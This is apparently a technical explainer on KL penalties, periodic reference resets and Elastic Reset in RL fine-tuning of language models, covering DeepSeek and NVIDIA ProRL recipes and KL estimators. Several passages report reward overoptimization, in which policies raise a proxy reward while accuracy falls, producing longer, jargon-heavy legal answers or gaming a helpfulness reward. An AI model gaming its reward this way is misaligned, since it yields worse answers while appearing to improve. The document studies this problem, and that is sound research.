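# Periodic reference resets and Elastic Reset in RL fine-tuning of language models

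## The KL penalty and the two kinds of reset

In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, a language model writes responses to prompts, a scoring rule gives each response a number (the reward), and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The initial model, written π0, is the model at the start of RL.

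Most RL fine-tuning also penalizes the policy for moving away from a second model, called the reference policy or anchor and written πref. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the initial model. Researchers have changed this setup in two ways, both called "resets", that act in opposite directions. Some periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy so that the policy can keep moving. Others pull the policy back toward an earlier state to undo side effects of training.

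### Rewards and their errors

The reward can come from a learned model or from a program (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to score the preferred ones higher. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the scores. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that these comparisons determine only the differences between scores on the same prompt, and that the reward model extrapolates when it scores responses unlike any in the data.

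In RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on long training runs for reasoning, uses typical rewards: a math answer earns 1 if a checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, and code earns the fraction of test cases it passes. Such a checker gives no credit for politeness or length, but its reward also doesn't reflect any other quality it doesn't check.

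A reward model approximates human judgment, and optimizing a policy hard against it eventually makes the policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the gold reward) in place of human judges and trained other reward models (the proxy rewards) on its labels. When they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, a decline usually called overoptimization. The gold score followed the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the initial model (a measure of distance defined below), and a and b are constants for a given proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

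Accuracy can start to fall early in training even as the proxy reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an RL run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, out of 476, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333. On a larger set of 320 examples, the finished model's accuracy had fallen by 0.43, and its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a similar problem with a learned reward for helpfulness, where the model learned to score higher on the reward model while its performance on complex reasoning got worse.

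Even with a flawless reward, there would be a reason to limit how far the policy moves from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Such a model has lost the variety it started with, and in practice often its fluency too.

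### The penalized objective and its optimum

The standard restraint uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x and responses y,

KL(π ‖ πref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / πref(y|x)].

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. In the direction written here, the average runs over the policy's own responses, so the penalty is large if the policy produces responses the reference would almost never write, but fairly small if it stops producing responses the reference would write. The penalty therefore does little to prevent a loss of variety. For example, a policy that drops half of the reference's probability mass and keeps the proportions within the other half has a divergence of only log 2, about 0.69 nats.

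RL fine-tuning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ πref),

where E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and the coefficient β sets the price of divergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that RLHF and RLVR share this form and differ only in the source of r, and that practical algorithms optimize approximations to it.

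For each prompt the best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π* gives each response its probability under the reference, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this formula into the objective shows that, for one prompt, J(π) equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. The optimal policy stays close to the reference when β is very large, and when β is near zero it concentrates on the highest-reward responses to which the reference gives nonzero probability.

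Consider a single prompt. The initial model gives a good answer, with reward 1, 10% of the time, and an answer with reward 0 otherwise. The reference is the initial model. With β = 1 the good answer has weight 0.1 × e ≈ 0.272 and everything else has weight 0.9, so the good answer's share is 0.272/1.172, or 23%. With β = 0.2 the weight becomes 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.84, and the share is 14.84/15.74, or 94%. In terms of odds, the best policy multiplies the odds of the good answer by exp(1/β). The first policy lies 0.07 nats from the initial model and the second 1.96 nats. (Measured in the other direction, from the initial model to the second policy, the divergence is 2.26.)

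### Why a fixed reference limits training

With β = 0.2, further training does not raise the probability of the good answer above 94%. Wang and colleagues derive the gradient, the direction in which each update moves the weights, and find that it pushes each sampled response in proportion to its reward minus β log(π/πref). At the start the policy equals the reference, so the logarithm is zero, and the good answer scores 1 while the rest score 0. As the good answer becomes more common than under the reference, its penalty grows. Bad answers become rarer than under the reference, so the same term gives them a bonus. At 94% both kinds of answer score 0.55 after this adjustment, so the updates no longer favor either.

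The ceiling is lower when the initial model is weaker. If the initial model finds the good answer once in a thousand attempts, then with β = 0.2 the policy can find it at most 13% of the time.

Lowering β to 0.15 would allow 99% in the 10% example, but it would also weaken the constraint on every response, including those that the proxy overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small case with three responses. The initial model produces the worst one 2% of the time, and the proxy scores it highest. The proxy ranks the two common responses correctly, so it looks informative on ordinary output, but multiplying the initial probabilities by exp(reward/β) shifts probability onto the rare bad response.

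Training with a weak penalty can be very slow even when the reward is correct. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which plain policy-gradient RL drives the probability of the best response close to zero while average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A penalty toward the initial model does not prevent this if it is weak enough to allow a near-optimal final policy. A strong penalty prevents the drop in probability but keeps the policy far from the optimum. This tradeoff is the main theoretical reason for moving the reference.

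Researchers disagree about how much protection the penalty provides. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the coefficient, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a bad proxy but doesn't fix the proxy. KL divergence is also a crude measure of damage, since accuracy in the legal run had already dropped by a third when the logged divergence was still below 0.01.

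Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, whichever is smaller. By this rule, ten times as much preference data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. They tested the rule by selecting among samples and reweighting them, rather than with RL runs, so it can guide the choice of divergence budget but gives little information about training dynamics.

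Several recent recipes for reasoning models, including OLMo 3 and Magistral, omit the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* keeps a small one, on the grounds that its starting model could already reason coherently and that this ability was worth preserving.

### Three models that are easy to confuse

RL code usually keeps another model besides the policy and the reference. Its role is clearest in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) calls the predominant algorithm for RL on reasoning. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in ten is correct, the correct one has an advantage of 3 and each wrong one has −0.33. The optimizer then makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative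 advantages less probable. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

The optimizer may take several steps on one batch of answers, and after the first step the policy differs slightly from the model that generated them, πold. The algorithm therefore keeps each token's probability under πold and computes the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Once this ratio leaves a set interval (0.8 to 1.4 in NVIDIA's runs), clipping removes the incentive to push it further out. The KL penalty toward πref is a separate term in GRPO.

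The policy changes at every update, πold is set to the current policy at every new batch, and πref normally stays fixed. Clipping restrains how far the policy moves on one batch, but it doesn't bound the total movement, because many small steps can add up to any distance. The KL penalty measures that total, but only while πref stays fixed.

### Moving the anchor and moving the policy

A reference reset copies the policy, or a recent snapshot of it, into πref and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. *Scaling Up RL* uses resets because the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training goes on, and the updates shrink. The NVIDIA team periodically copied a recent policy into the reference and restarted the optimizer state, which is the running gradient statistics the optimizer keeps between updates. In the 10% example, a reset at 94% immediately brings the penalty to zero, and the odds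 of the good answer can then grow again from their new level.

A policy reset copies earlier weights into the policy, which undoes some of the change made by training. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a remedy for drift, the loss of fluency or of other abilities that the reward does not measure. Elastic Reset returns the policy to a running average of its own weights, because returning it to the initial model can greatly reduce performance. Zhang and Ba note that this average does not serve as the reference, unlike in methods that use a moving average as the anchor.

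The example shows how the two kinds of reset affect local and cumulative divergence differently. Local divergence is the policy's KL divergence from the current reference, and cumulative divergence is its KL divergence from the initial model. For simplicity, the last row shows a complete return to the initial model.

| State (β = 0.2) | Good answers | Local divergence | Cumulative divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
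| Trained to the optimum | 94% | 1.96 nats | 1.96 nats |
| Just after a reference reset | 94% | 0 | 1.96 nats |
| Just after a full policy reset | 10% | 0 | 0 |

A training log that records only local divergence would show the same drop to zero in both cases, even though the policy does not move in one of them.

Whether further movement helps depends on which responses the policy can still produce by sampling. Entropy measures how spread out its choices are, and low entropy means that repeated samples look much alike. Coverage is the probability that the policy still gives to good responses. Huang and colleagues measure it by the average number of samples needed to find a best response, which is ten for the initial model in the example. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so the same model has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of 81%. A policy reset can immediately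 change all three measures, but a reference reset cannot, because it does not change the policy.

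## Replacing the reference with a recent checkpoint, step by step

A reference reset adds a single operation, a copy of weights, to an ordinary RL run. The run then proceeds as follows.

1. Copy the initial model into πref. Choose the coefficient β and a rule for resetting, which can be a fixed number of training steps, a warning sign in the logs, or both.
2. Record the current policy as πold, sample answers to a batch of prompts from it, and score them.
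3. Look up the probability of every sampled token under πref, estimate the divergence from these probabilities, and add β times the estimate to the loss. Take one or more optimizer steps.
4. Log the estimated local divergence and, every so often, test the policy on held-out problems.
5. When the rule calls for a reset, copy the current policy, or another recent checkpoint, into πref.
6. Keep the optimizer's running statistics or set them to zero.
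7. Return to step 2.

Replacing the reference with the current policy removes the initial model from the loss. The policy itself doesn't change, and the local divergence drops to zero, as in the earlier example. The ratio w = πref/πθ, which is a sampled token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy πθ, becomes 1 for every token. The penalty's gradient is then zero, so the first update after a reset is the same as an update with no KL penalty. The penalty affects updates again only once the policy moves away from the new reference. If later updates make a token 10% less likely than it was at the reset, w rises to 1.11 and the penalty pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of about 0.11β.

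### The DeepSeek recipes

The procedure goes back at least to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. In its iterative version of the algorithm, each round starts by copying the policy into the reference and then runs a set number of ordinary GRPO steps. Between rounds, *DeepSeekMath* also retrained the reward model on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% of the older data, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. Two rounds produced clear gains on two benchmarks, mostly in the first round. The reference and the reward model changed together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

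*DeepSeek-R1* uses reference replacement by itself. The team replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, both for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone, and in the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1. Each step used 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 questions. The system generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps, so πold changed every 16 steps and each reference lasted for 25 of these batches. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which allows for 25 replacements before the end.

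DeepSeek explains that a policy trained for thousands of steps can move far from the initial reference, and that renewing the reference balances room for exploration against stability. The paper cites no comparison to support this. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run, so regular replacement is at least compatible with a long period of improvement on verifiable rewards.

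NVIDIA has published two recipes that differ from DeepSeek's and from each other. *Scaling Up RL* describes occasional resets that the team made after looking at the logs. *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, a blog post on a later version of the method, describes resets on a regular schedule, with additional resets triggered by certain conditions.

| Recipe | β | When the reference changes | Optimizer state | Estimator |
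|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath*, iterative GRPO | 0.04 (main run) | Start of each round | No reset listed | k3 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Every 400 steps | No reset listed | k3 |
| *Scaling Up RL* | 0.0001 | When validation scores fall or stall | Cleared | k3 |
| NVIDIA, ProRL v2 | Not given | Every 200–500 steps, or on a KL spike or stalled validation | Kept | k2 |

The last column refers to formulas for estimating the divergence, explained below.

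### Choosing the moment and the checkpoint

Resetting the reference at a fixed interval is easy to reproduce and requires no judgment during the run, but it copies the policy in whatever state it is in at that step. Resetting only when a trigger condition is met avoids needless resets, but someone has to define the condition.

Validation scores can stall because the penalty has become too restrictive, but also because the model has run out of useful prompts or because all its answers to a given prompt now earn the same reward. A new reference helps only if the penalty is the obstacle. A spike in the KL divergence shows that the policy has moved sharply away from the reference on at least a few tokens. Resetting the reference to the current policy at that point removes the spike from the log, and the penalty then keeps the policy close to the changed behavior, whether good or bad.

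Resets triggered by validation scores can also inflate the final results. *Scaling Up RL* used a validation set that included parts of benchmarks later used for evaluation, such as AIME 2024 and Codeforces. Timing resets by these scores tunes the run to those benchmarks to some degree, so some of the gain on them may not carry over to other tasks.

The choice of checkpoint matters most after validation scores decline. NVIDIA's ProRL v2 post is ambiguous about which checkpoint to use, describing the new reference as the current policy in one place and as the current best checkpoint in another. Suppose validation scores peaked at step 1,000 and the policy is now at step 1,200. If the team copies the weights from step 1,200, the penalty falls to zero and does not pull the policy back toward its better state. If the team copies the weights from step 1,000, the local divergence falls but does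 not reach zero, and the penalty pulls the policy toward the better checkpoint with a strength that depends on β. If the team also restarts the policy from step 1,000, it has carried out a policy reset as well.

The interval determines how much of the policy's movement the penalty can measure. With a very long interval, the reference acts like a fixed one. The shortest useful interval is a single batch, so that πref and πold are the same model. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) used a one-batch interval for a GRPO baseline, with β = 0.04, because its small transformers were trained from scratch and there was no initial model worth preserving. The task was to output a short sequence of tokens, with a reward only if the whole sequence was right. For seven-token sequences, the baseline's final error rate was 14.5%, compared with 66.6% without the KL term. For eight-token sequences,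 the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%.

When the reference is reset at every batch, the penalty has an effect only because GRPO made several passes over each batch. On the first update, the policy still equals the reference, so the penalty's gradient is zero. From the second update on, the penalty keeps the policy near the model that produced the data. In a run with one update per batch, like the main run in *DeepSeekMath*, resetting at every batch would leave the penalty with no effect.

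Kaddour also tried leaving out of the loss every group whose answers all earned the same reward. The final error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%, even though such groups carry no reward signal. Kaddour's explanation is that on later passes these groups still pull the policy back toward the snapshot. This is good evidence that a very recent reference can stabilize training, but it comes from tiny models and a β 400 times the one in *Scaling Up RL*, so it does not indicate the right interval for a large language model. DeepSeek and NVIDIA arrived at similar intervals, in the hundreds of steps, but give no derivation for them.

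How often to reset also depends on the penalty coefficient β. With a small β, the policy can move far from the reference before the penalty matters, so there is less reason to reset often. With a larger β, the policy sooner reaches the point where the penalty stops it from moving further. If each interval lasts until that point, the resets make the whole run a form of mirror descent, a known optimization method covered in a later section.

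### How the code estimates the divergence

Nobody can compute the KL sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the tokens that the policy actually sampled. Three formulas are common:

k1 = −log w,  k2 = (log w)²/2,  k3 = w − log w − 1.

If the tokens come from the current policy, the averages of k1 and k3 equal the true divergence. For a single token, k1 is often negative, while k2 and k3 never are. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes k2 as biased but less noisy than k1, and k3 as unbiased and low in noise. Its description of k3 holds while the policy is near the reference, but fails badly for a token that the policy has almost stopped producing.

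A token with a probability of 50% under the reference and 0.1% under the policy has w = 500. Since ln 500 is about 6.21, k2 = 6.21²/2, or about 19, and k3 = 500 − 6.21 − 1, or about 493. If this token occurs once in an answer of 8,000 tokens, and the other tokens contribute 0.001 each on average, it raises the average k3 from 0.001 to about 0.063 but the average k2 to only 0.0034. A few tokens can therefore produce a KL spike even when the model writes nearly everything else as it did before, and two teams watching the same policy with different estimators could disagree about whether a spike has happened. It makes sense to check which tokens caused a spike before using it as a trigger.

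When the estimate is part of the loss, as in GRPO, its effect on training depends on its gradient, not its logged value. Differentiating k3 shows that the penalty acts on each sampled token as if it added β(w − 1) to that token's advantage. With k2, the added term is β log w. The table lists both terms without the factor β.

| w | Meaning | k2 | k3 | Push from k2 | Push from k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
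| 1 | Just after a reset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Policy makes the token 10 times rarer | 2.7 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 500 | 500 times rarer | 19 | 493 | 6.2 | 499 |
| 0.002 | 500 times more common | 19 | 5.2 | −6.2 | −0.998 |

The push from k3 grows without limit for tokens the policy has nearly dropped, but it never exceeds β for tokens the policy has come to overuse.

The reason is that k3's gradient belongs to a different divergence from its value. On average, it is the token-by-token gradient of KL(πref ‖ π), whereas the objective uses KL(π ‖ πref). *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) points out this mismatch. The mismatch is partly useful, because KL(πref ‖ π) penalizes a policy for dropping things that the reference would write. But the penalty comes through rare, very large gradients. In the example, the policy samples the neglected token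 once in a thousand tries. The average push is 0.5 from k3 and 0.006 from k2, but all of k3's push comes from that one sample in a thousand.

Unlike k3, k2 has a biased value, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that its gradient is correct on average for the intended divergence as long as the samples come from the current policy. If the samples come from a slightly older policy, k2's gradient is also biased, though generally less than k3's.

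The choice can affect stability. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* found gradient spikes with k3 and stable training only with k2 in its experiments on diffusion language models, which generate text by a different process from ordinary ones. It applied the estimators to whole sequences, where the ratios can become far more extreme than for single tokens. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They found that k3 in the loss was stable, but they got better models by subtracting k1 from the reward, which gives the correct gradient. They did not test k2, and they kept the reference fixed.

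Their analysis implies that a reference reset has no effect on training if the code puts k1 directly into the loss. The gradient of k1 is the gradient of log πθ, which does not depend on πref, so the reset changes only the logged divergence.

NVIDIA's ProRL v2 uses k2 and limits log w to the range from −10 to 10. This caps k2 at 50 per token, where k3 would reach about 22,000. It should make the KL log a steadier basis for a trigger. (The published formula has πold in the ratio. The penalty can only influence the policy if the code uses πθ there.)

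### Can the penalty dominate at β = 0.0001?

*Scaling Up RL* justifies its resets by saying that the KL term "may increasingly dominate the loss". We can use the rule for k3 to check this claim at the coefficient the team used. The check below is a calculation from the formulas, not a measurement of NVIDIA's run.

With β = 0.0001, the token with w = 500 receives an extra advantage of 0.0001 × 499, or about 0.05. Advantages in GRPO are typically between about 0.3 and 3 in size. The penalty reaches 1 only when w = 10,001, meaning that the policy has made the token about ten thousand times rarer than it was under the reference. The policy seldom samples such tokens.

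The penalty's average push is also limited. For tokens sampled from the current policy, the average size of w − 1 equals the sum of |πref − πθ| over all possible tokens, which cannot exceed 2. So the average push is at most 0.0002 per token, however far the policy has moved. In NVIDIA's setup, with 16 answers per prompt and right-or-wrong scoring, the average size of the advantage is at least about 0.48. This minimum occurs when only one answer is right or only one is wrong, because the team filtered out prompts on which all the answers scored the same. The reward's average push is therefore at least 2,400 times as large as the penalty's.

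This makes it unlikely that the penalty overwhelmed the reward in a typical update. The fixed-reference ceiling from the previous section has no practical effect either, since with β = 0.0001 the best policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(10,000).

The claim is more plausible if it refers to the loss value. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the reward part of the loss stays close to zero even when its gradient is large, and almost any KL term will look large beside it in a log.

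Three things could still give the penalty more influence than the averages suggest. The reward's pushes point in different directions for different answers and partly cancel, while the penalty keeps pushing toward the same reference for thousands of steps. Samples from πold can include tokens that the policy has dropped since, for which the limit of 2 does not hold. And the formula in *Scaling Up RL* has the ratio for a whole response, which reaches extreme values much more easily than a ratio for one token. (The team trained with the open-source library verl, and Shah and colleagues list its paper among those that work token by token, so the third possibility is less likely.)

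Even a penalty too weak to dominate any single update seems to affect a long run. *Scaling Up RL* compared runs with and without the penalty and found that even β = 0.0001 slowed the collapse of entropy. But if the penalty was this weak, some of the benefit of NVIDIA's resets may have come from something other than the new reference, most obviously from resetting the optimizer state, which the team did at the same time.

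By the same limit, the average push in the DeepSeek recipes is at most 0.002 with β = 0.001 and 0.08 with β = 0.04. It is much more plausible that an old reference holds the policy back at β = 0.04.

### Keeping or clearing the optimizer state

Most language-model training uses Adam or its close relative AdamW. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients g and a running average v of their squares. With the usual settings, each update computes

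m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,  v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²,

and then moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. Both averages start at zero, which would make them too small at first, so Adam divides them by correction factors that approach 1 as training continues.

The argument for clearing these averages is that they come from a loss function that is no longer in use. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach, 2023) tested this on agents that learn to play Atari games. The agents train a network to predict future scores, with targets computed from a frozen copy of the network. Every K updates, usually 8,000, the algorithm replaces the frozen copy with the current network, much as a reference reset replaces the reference with a recent checkpoint.

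The cosine similarity between m and the new gradient, averaged over 12 games, fell from 0.389 just before a replacement to −0.002 just after, so the accumulated direction was no longer useful. Clearing both averages, m and v, at each replacement improved the median score for every K tested except 1, and the improvement persisted on the full set of 55 games. Clearing only m did little, while clearing only v gave much of the benefit.

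The difference between m and v makes sense given how long each lasts. After 22 updates, less than a tenth of the old m remains. Two thirds of the old v remains after 400 updates, and it takes about 690 to fall by half. An outdated m therefore corrects itself quickly even if it isn't cleared, while an outdated v can distort the step sizes for an entire interval between resets. For example, if a burst of very large gradients preceded the reset, v stays high and the steps stay small long afterward. Clearing v would restore normal steps at once, which would look just like the effect of relaxing an overly strong penalty.

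The Atari result may carry over only partly. In those agents, the frozen copy supplies the target for the whole loss, so replacing it changes the entire loss. In RL fine-tuning, the reference affects only the penalty, so the reward's gradient is the same immediately before and after a reset. With β near 0.0001, the total gradient hardly changes, and Adam's averages stay about as accurate as before. That favors keeping them, as NVIDIA does in ProRL v2. Clearing them is easier to justify when the data or the reward changes at the same time, as happened at several resets in *Scaling Up RL*.

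Asadi and colleagues also cleared the optimizer state at random times, with the same average frequency, and still saw a moderate improvement. Some of the benefit therefore does not depend on a change in the loss. To credit the new reference in a language-model experiment, researchers would need a comparison run in which they clear the optimizer state but leave the reference unchanged.

Clearing also directly affects step size. On the first update afterwards, the corrected m equals g and the corrected v equals g², so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by essentially the full learning rate, however small its gradient is. Normally, a weight whose gradients are mostly noise moves by only about 0.23 of the learning rate, because successive gradients cancel in m. For such weights, the first step after clearing is roughly four times the usual size, and the excess fades over the next couple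 of dozen updates. This is consistent with the exception at K = 1, where Asadi and colleagues found that clearing after every update worked poorly. Clearing that often means each update uses only the sign of the gradient.

When a team resets the reference and clears the optimizer together, these oversized steps happen when the KL penalty is at or near zero. Raising the learning rate gradually after each reset would be a simple precaution. *Scaling Up RL* reports a constant learning rate.

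## Reference resets in NVIDIA's prolonged reasoning runs

*Scaling Up RL* describes a long training effort in which the NVIDIA team reset the reference several times and recorded what went wrong before the resets. The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, so it could reason at length before RL began.

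The training data contained about 136,000 tasks in five domains: 40,000 math problems, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming problems and 10,000 instruction-following tasks. Math and science answers earned a reward of 1 or 0, while the other domains gave partial credit. The science questions came from a noisy collection of 274,000, from which the team kept only those where GPT-4o judged that DeepSeek-R1's answer agreed with the source.

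For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, and the optimizer made four updates on each batch. The penalty coefficient β was 0.0001. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or roughly three weeks. The paper's introduction mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but NVIDIA's later post on version 2 of ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) gives 2,000 steps for the first version. The lower figure is much more plausible on this hardware, since 200,000 steps in three weeks would leave nine seconds per batch.

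### The eight runs

The team divided training into eight consecutive runs. They watched the KL divergence, entropy, answer length and validation scores, and intervened when these looked bad. Their main intervention was the combined reset of reference and optimizer state, which they call a hard reset. (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) lists "policy resetting" among ProRL's techniques, but ProRL resets the reference and leaves the policy's weights alone.)

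| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, with every domain except instruction following | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | New instruction-following data | Answers suddenly became much longer |
| 4–5 | Penalty for answers that do not end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, then gains leveled off |
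| 6–7 | 32 answers per prompt instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores and answer length rose together |
| 8 | Context of 16,000 tokens, back to 16 answers | Small gains on hard math, larger ones elsewhere |

In Run 1, the policy first learned to write shorter answers because the 8,000-token limit cut off many of its long ones. Answers then grew longer again as validation scores improved. When the team continued Run 1, the validation score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. After a hard reset, the team resumed training as Run 2, with the same settings, and the scores recovered and kept rising.

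Run 3 ended because the policy had begun to repeat its answers without stopping. The team treated this as a fault in the reward and penalized answers that did not terminate. Validation scores had leveled off by the end of Run 5. The next two hard resets came in Runs 6 and 7, along with a doubling of the number of answers per prompt. The team also mentions plateaus that came with a sudden rise in KL divergence, but does not say in which runs they occurred.

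These are the only hard resets that the run-by-run account ties to specific runs. There were probably others, since the team says a hard reset is also a convenient time to add data or change the reward, and it made such changes at Runs 3 and 4.

The final model improved on the starting model by 14.7 percentage points in math, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles, according to the abstract. The introduction also reports gains of 25.1 points in science and 18.1 in instruction following. The results section gives different figures for three of these domains: 15.7 in math, 25.9 in science and 22.0 in instruction following. The team does not explain the differences.

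The logic figure overstates the gain in reasoning. The starting model usually put its final answer in a LaTeX box instead of between the tags the puzzle prompts required, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic and algebra. RL fixed the formatting, and the model then scored high on the easy puzzles. It often made little progress on several harder categories, including games and abstract visual patterns.

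### What the runs show about resets

Run 2 provides the best evidence because the team reports no change of data, reward or settings between Runs 1 and 2, and they know what happened when they extended Run 1 without a reset. But the hard reset changed both the reference and the optimizer state, so either could have caused the recovery. The team also doesn't say which checkpoint Run 2 started from. If it was from before the drop, restoring the earlier weights undid the damage, and the new reference may have contributed nothing.

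The sudden decline on Codeforces also fits the official explanation poorly, because a policy held back by an old reference should stop improving rather than get worse. Relaxing a restraint is not an obvious cure for instability, but clearing distorted optimizer statistics could be, for the reasons given in the previous section. Chance is a third possibility, since the comparison involves one extended run and one restarted run, and a restart usually also changes the order of the data and the random samples.

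The later resets are even harder to interpret because the team also changed other settings, any of which could have ended a plateau. In Runs 6 and 7 it doubled the number of answers per prompt, which by itself gives the policy more chances to solve a hard problem. In Run 8 it doubled the context length and halved the number of answers.

No run repeats the full recipe with only the reference resets removed, and the paper's section on resets shows only the extension of Run 1. The team did run ablations, which change one component at a time, for several other parts of the recipe. For example, they trained with sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 in both Run 1 and Run 7, and training was more stable at 1.2 both times. They also compared clipping ranges, prompt filtering and methods of preserving entropy.

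A proper control would train several copies of the policy from the same checkpoint, such as the end of Run 1, with the same data and settings except for the following.

| Copy | Reference | Optimizer state | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | Old | Kept | 0.0001 |
| Reset the reference only | New | Kept | 0.0001 |
| Clear the optimizer only | Old | Cleared | 0.0001 |
| Hard reset | New | Cleared | 0.0001 |
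| Drop the penalty | None | Kept | 0 |

If the second copy recovered and the third did not, the new reference would explain the recovery. Right after a reset the penalty has no gradient, so the second and fifth copies begin with the same update. If they also ended up with the same scores, a reset would help only by removing the old penalty, and the team could have dropped the penalty instead.

The experiment would need several random seeds per copy and test problems that nobody had used to time the resets. At about eight GPU-hours per step, training five copies for 300 steps with three seeds each would take 36,000 GPU-hours, more than twice the compute budget of the original project. Even one seed per copy would take 12,000 GPU-hours.

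In RLHF, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, between periodic resets and a fixed reference whose coefficient fell to β/i in the i-th interval. If training converges in every interval, the two methods have the same optimum. Each reset lets the odds of a good answer grow by another factor of exp(1/β), so the total factor after i intervals is exp(i/β), the same as with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. Lowering the coefficient worked better than keeping it fixed, and resets worked better still. The suggested reason is that a new reference keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, while a weaker penalty toward the initial model does not. This is evidence that moving the reference can do more than loosen the constraint. It is unknown whether the result carries over to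 rewards from answer checkers, with a β as small as NVIDIA's.

### ProRL v2

In August 2025 NVIDIA published ProRL v2, which trained the same kind of model for more than 3,000 steps. The team now reset the reference every 200 to 500 steps or on a trigger. It also switched to the k2 estimator and stopped clearing the optimizer state.

ProRL v2 also changed how advantages are normalized, dividing them by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of that of each prompt's group. It lowered the upper clipping limit from 1.4 to 1.28 and cut the context from 16,000 tokens back to 8,000. It added a reward term favoring short answers, which the team switched on and off in cycles, for example 100 updates on and 500 off. Because resets happened at least every 500 steps, each such cycle contained at least one, so a jump in the scores could come from the reset or from the change in the length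 term.

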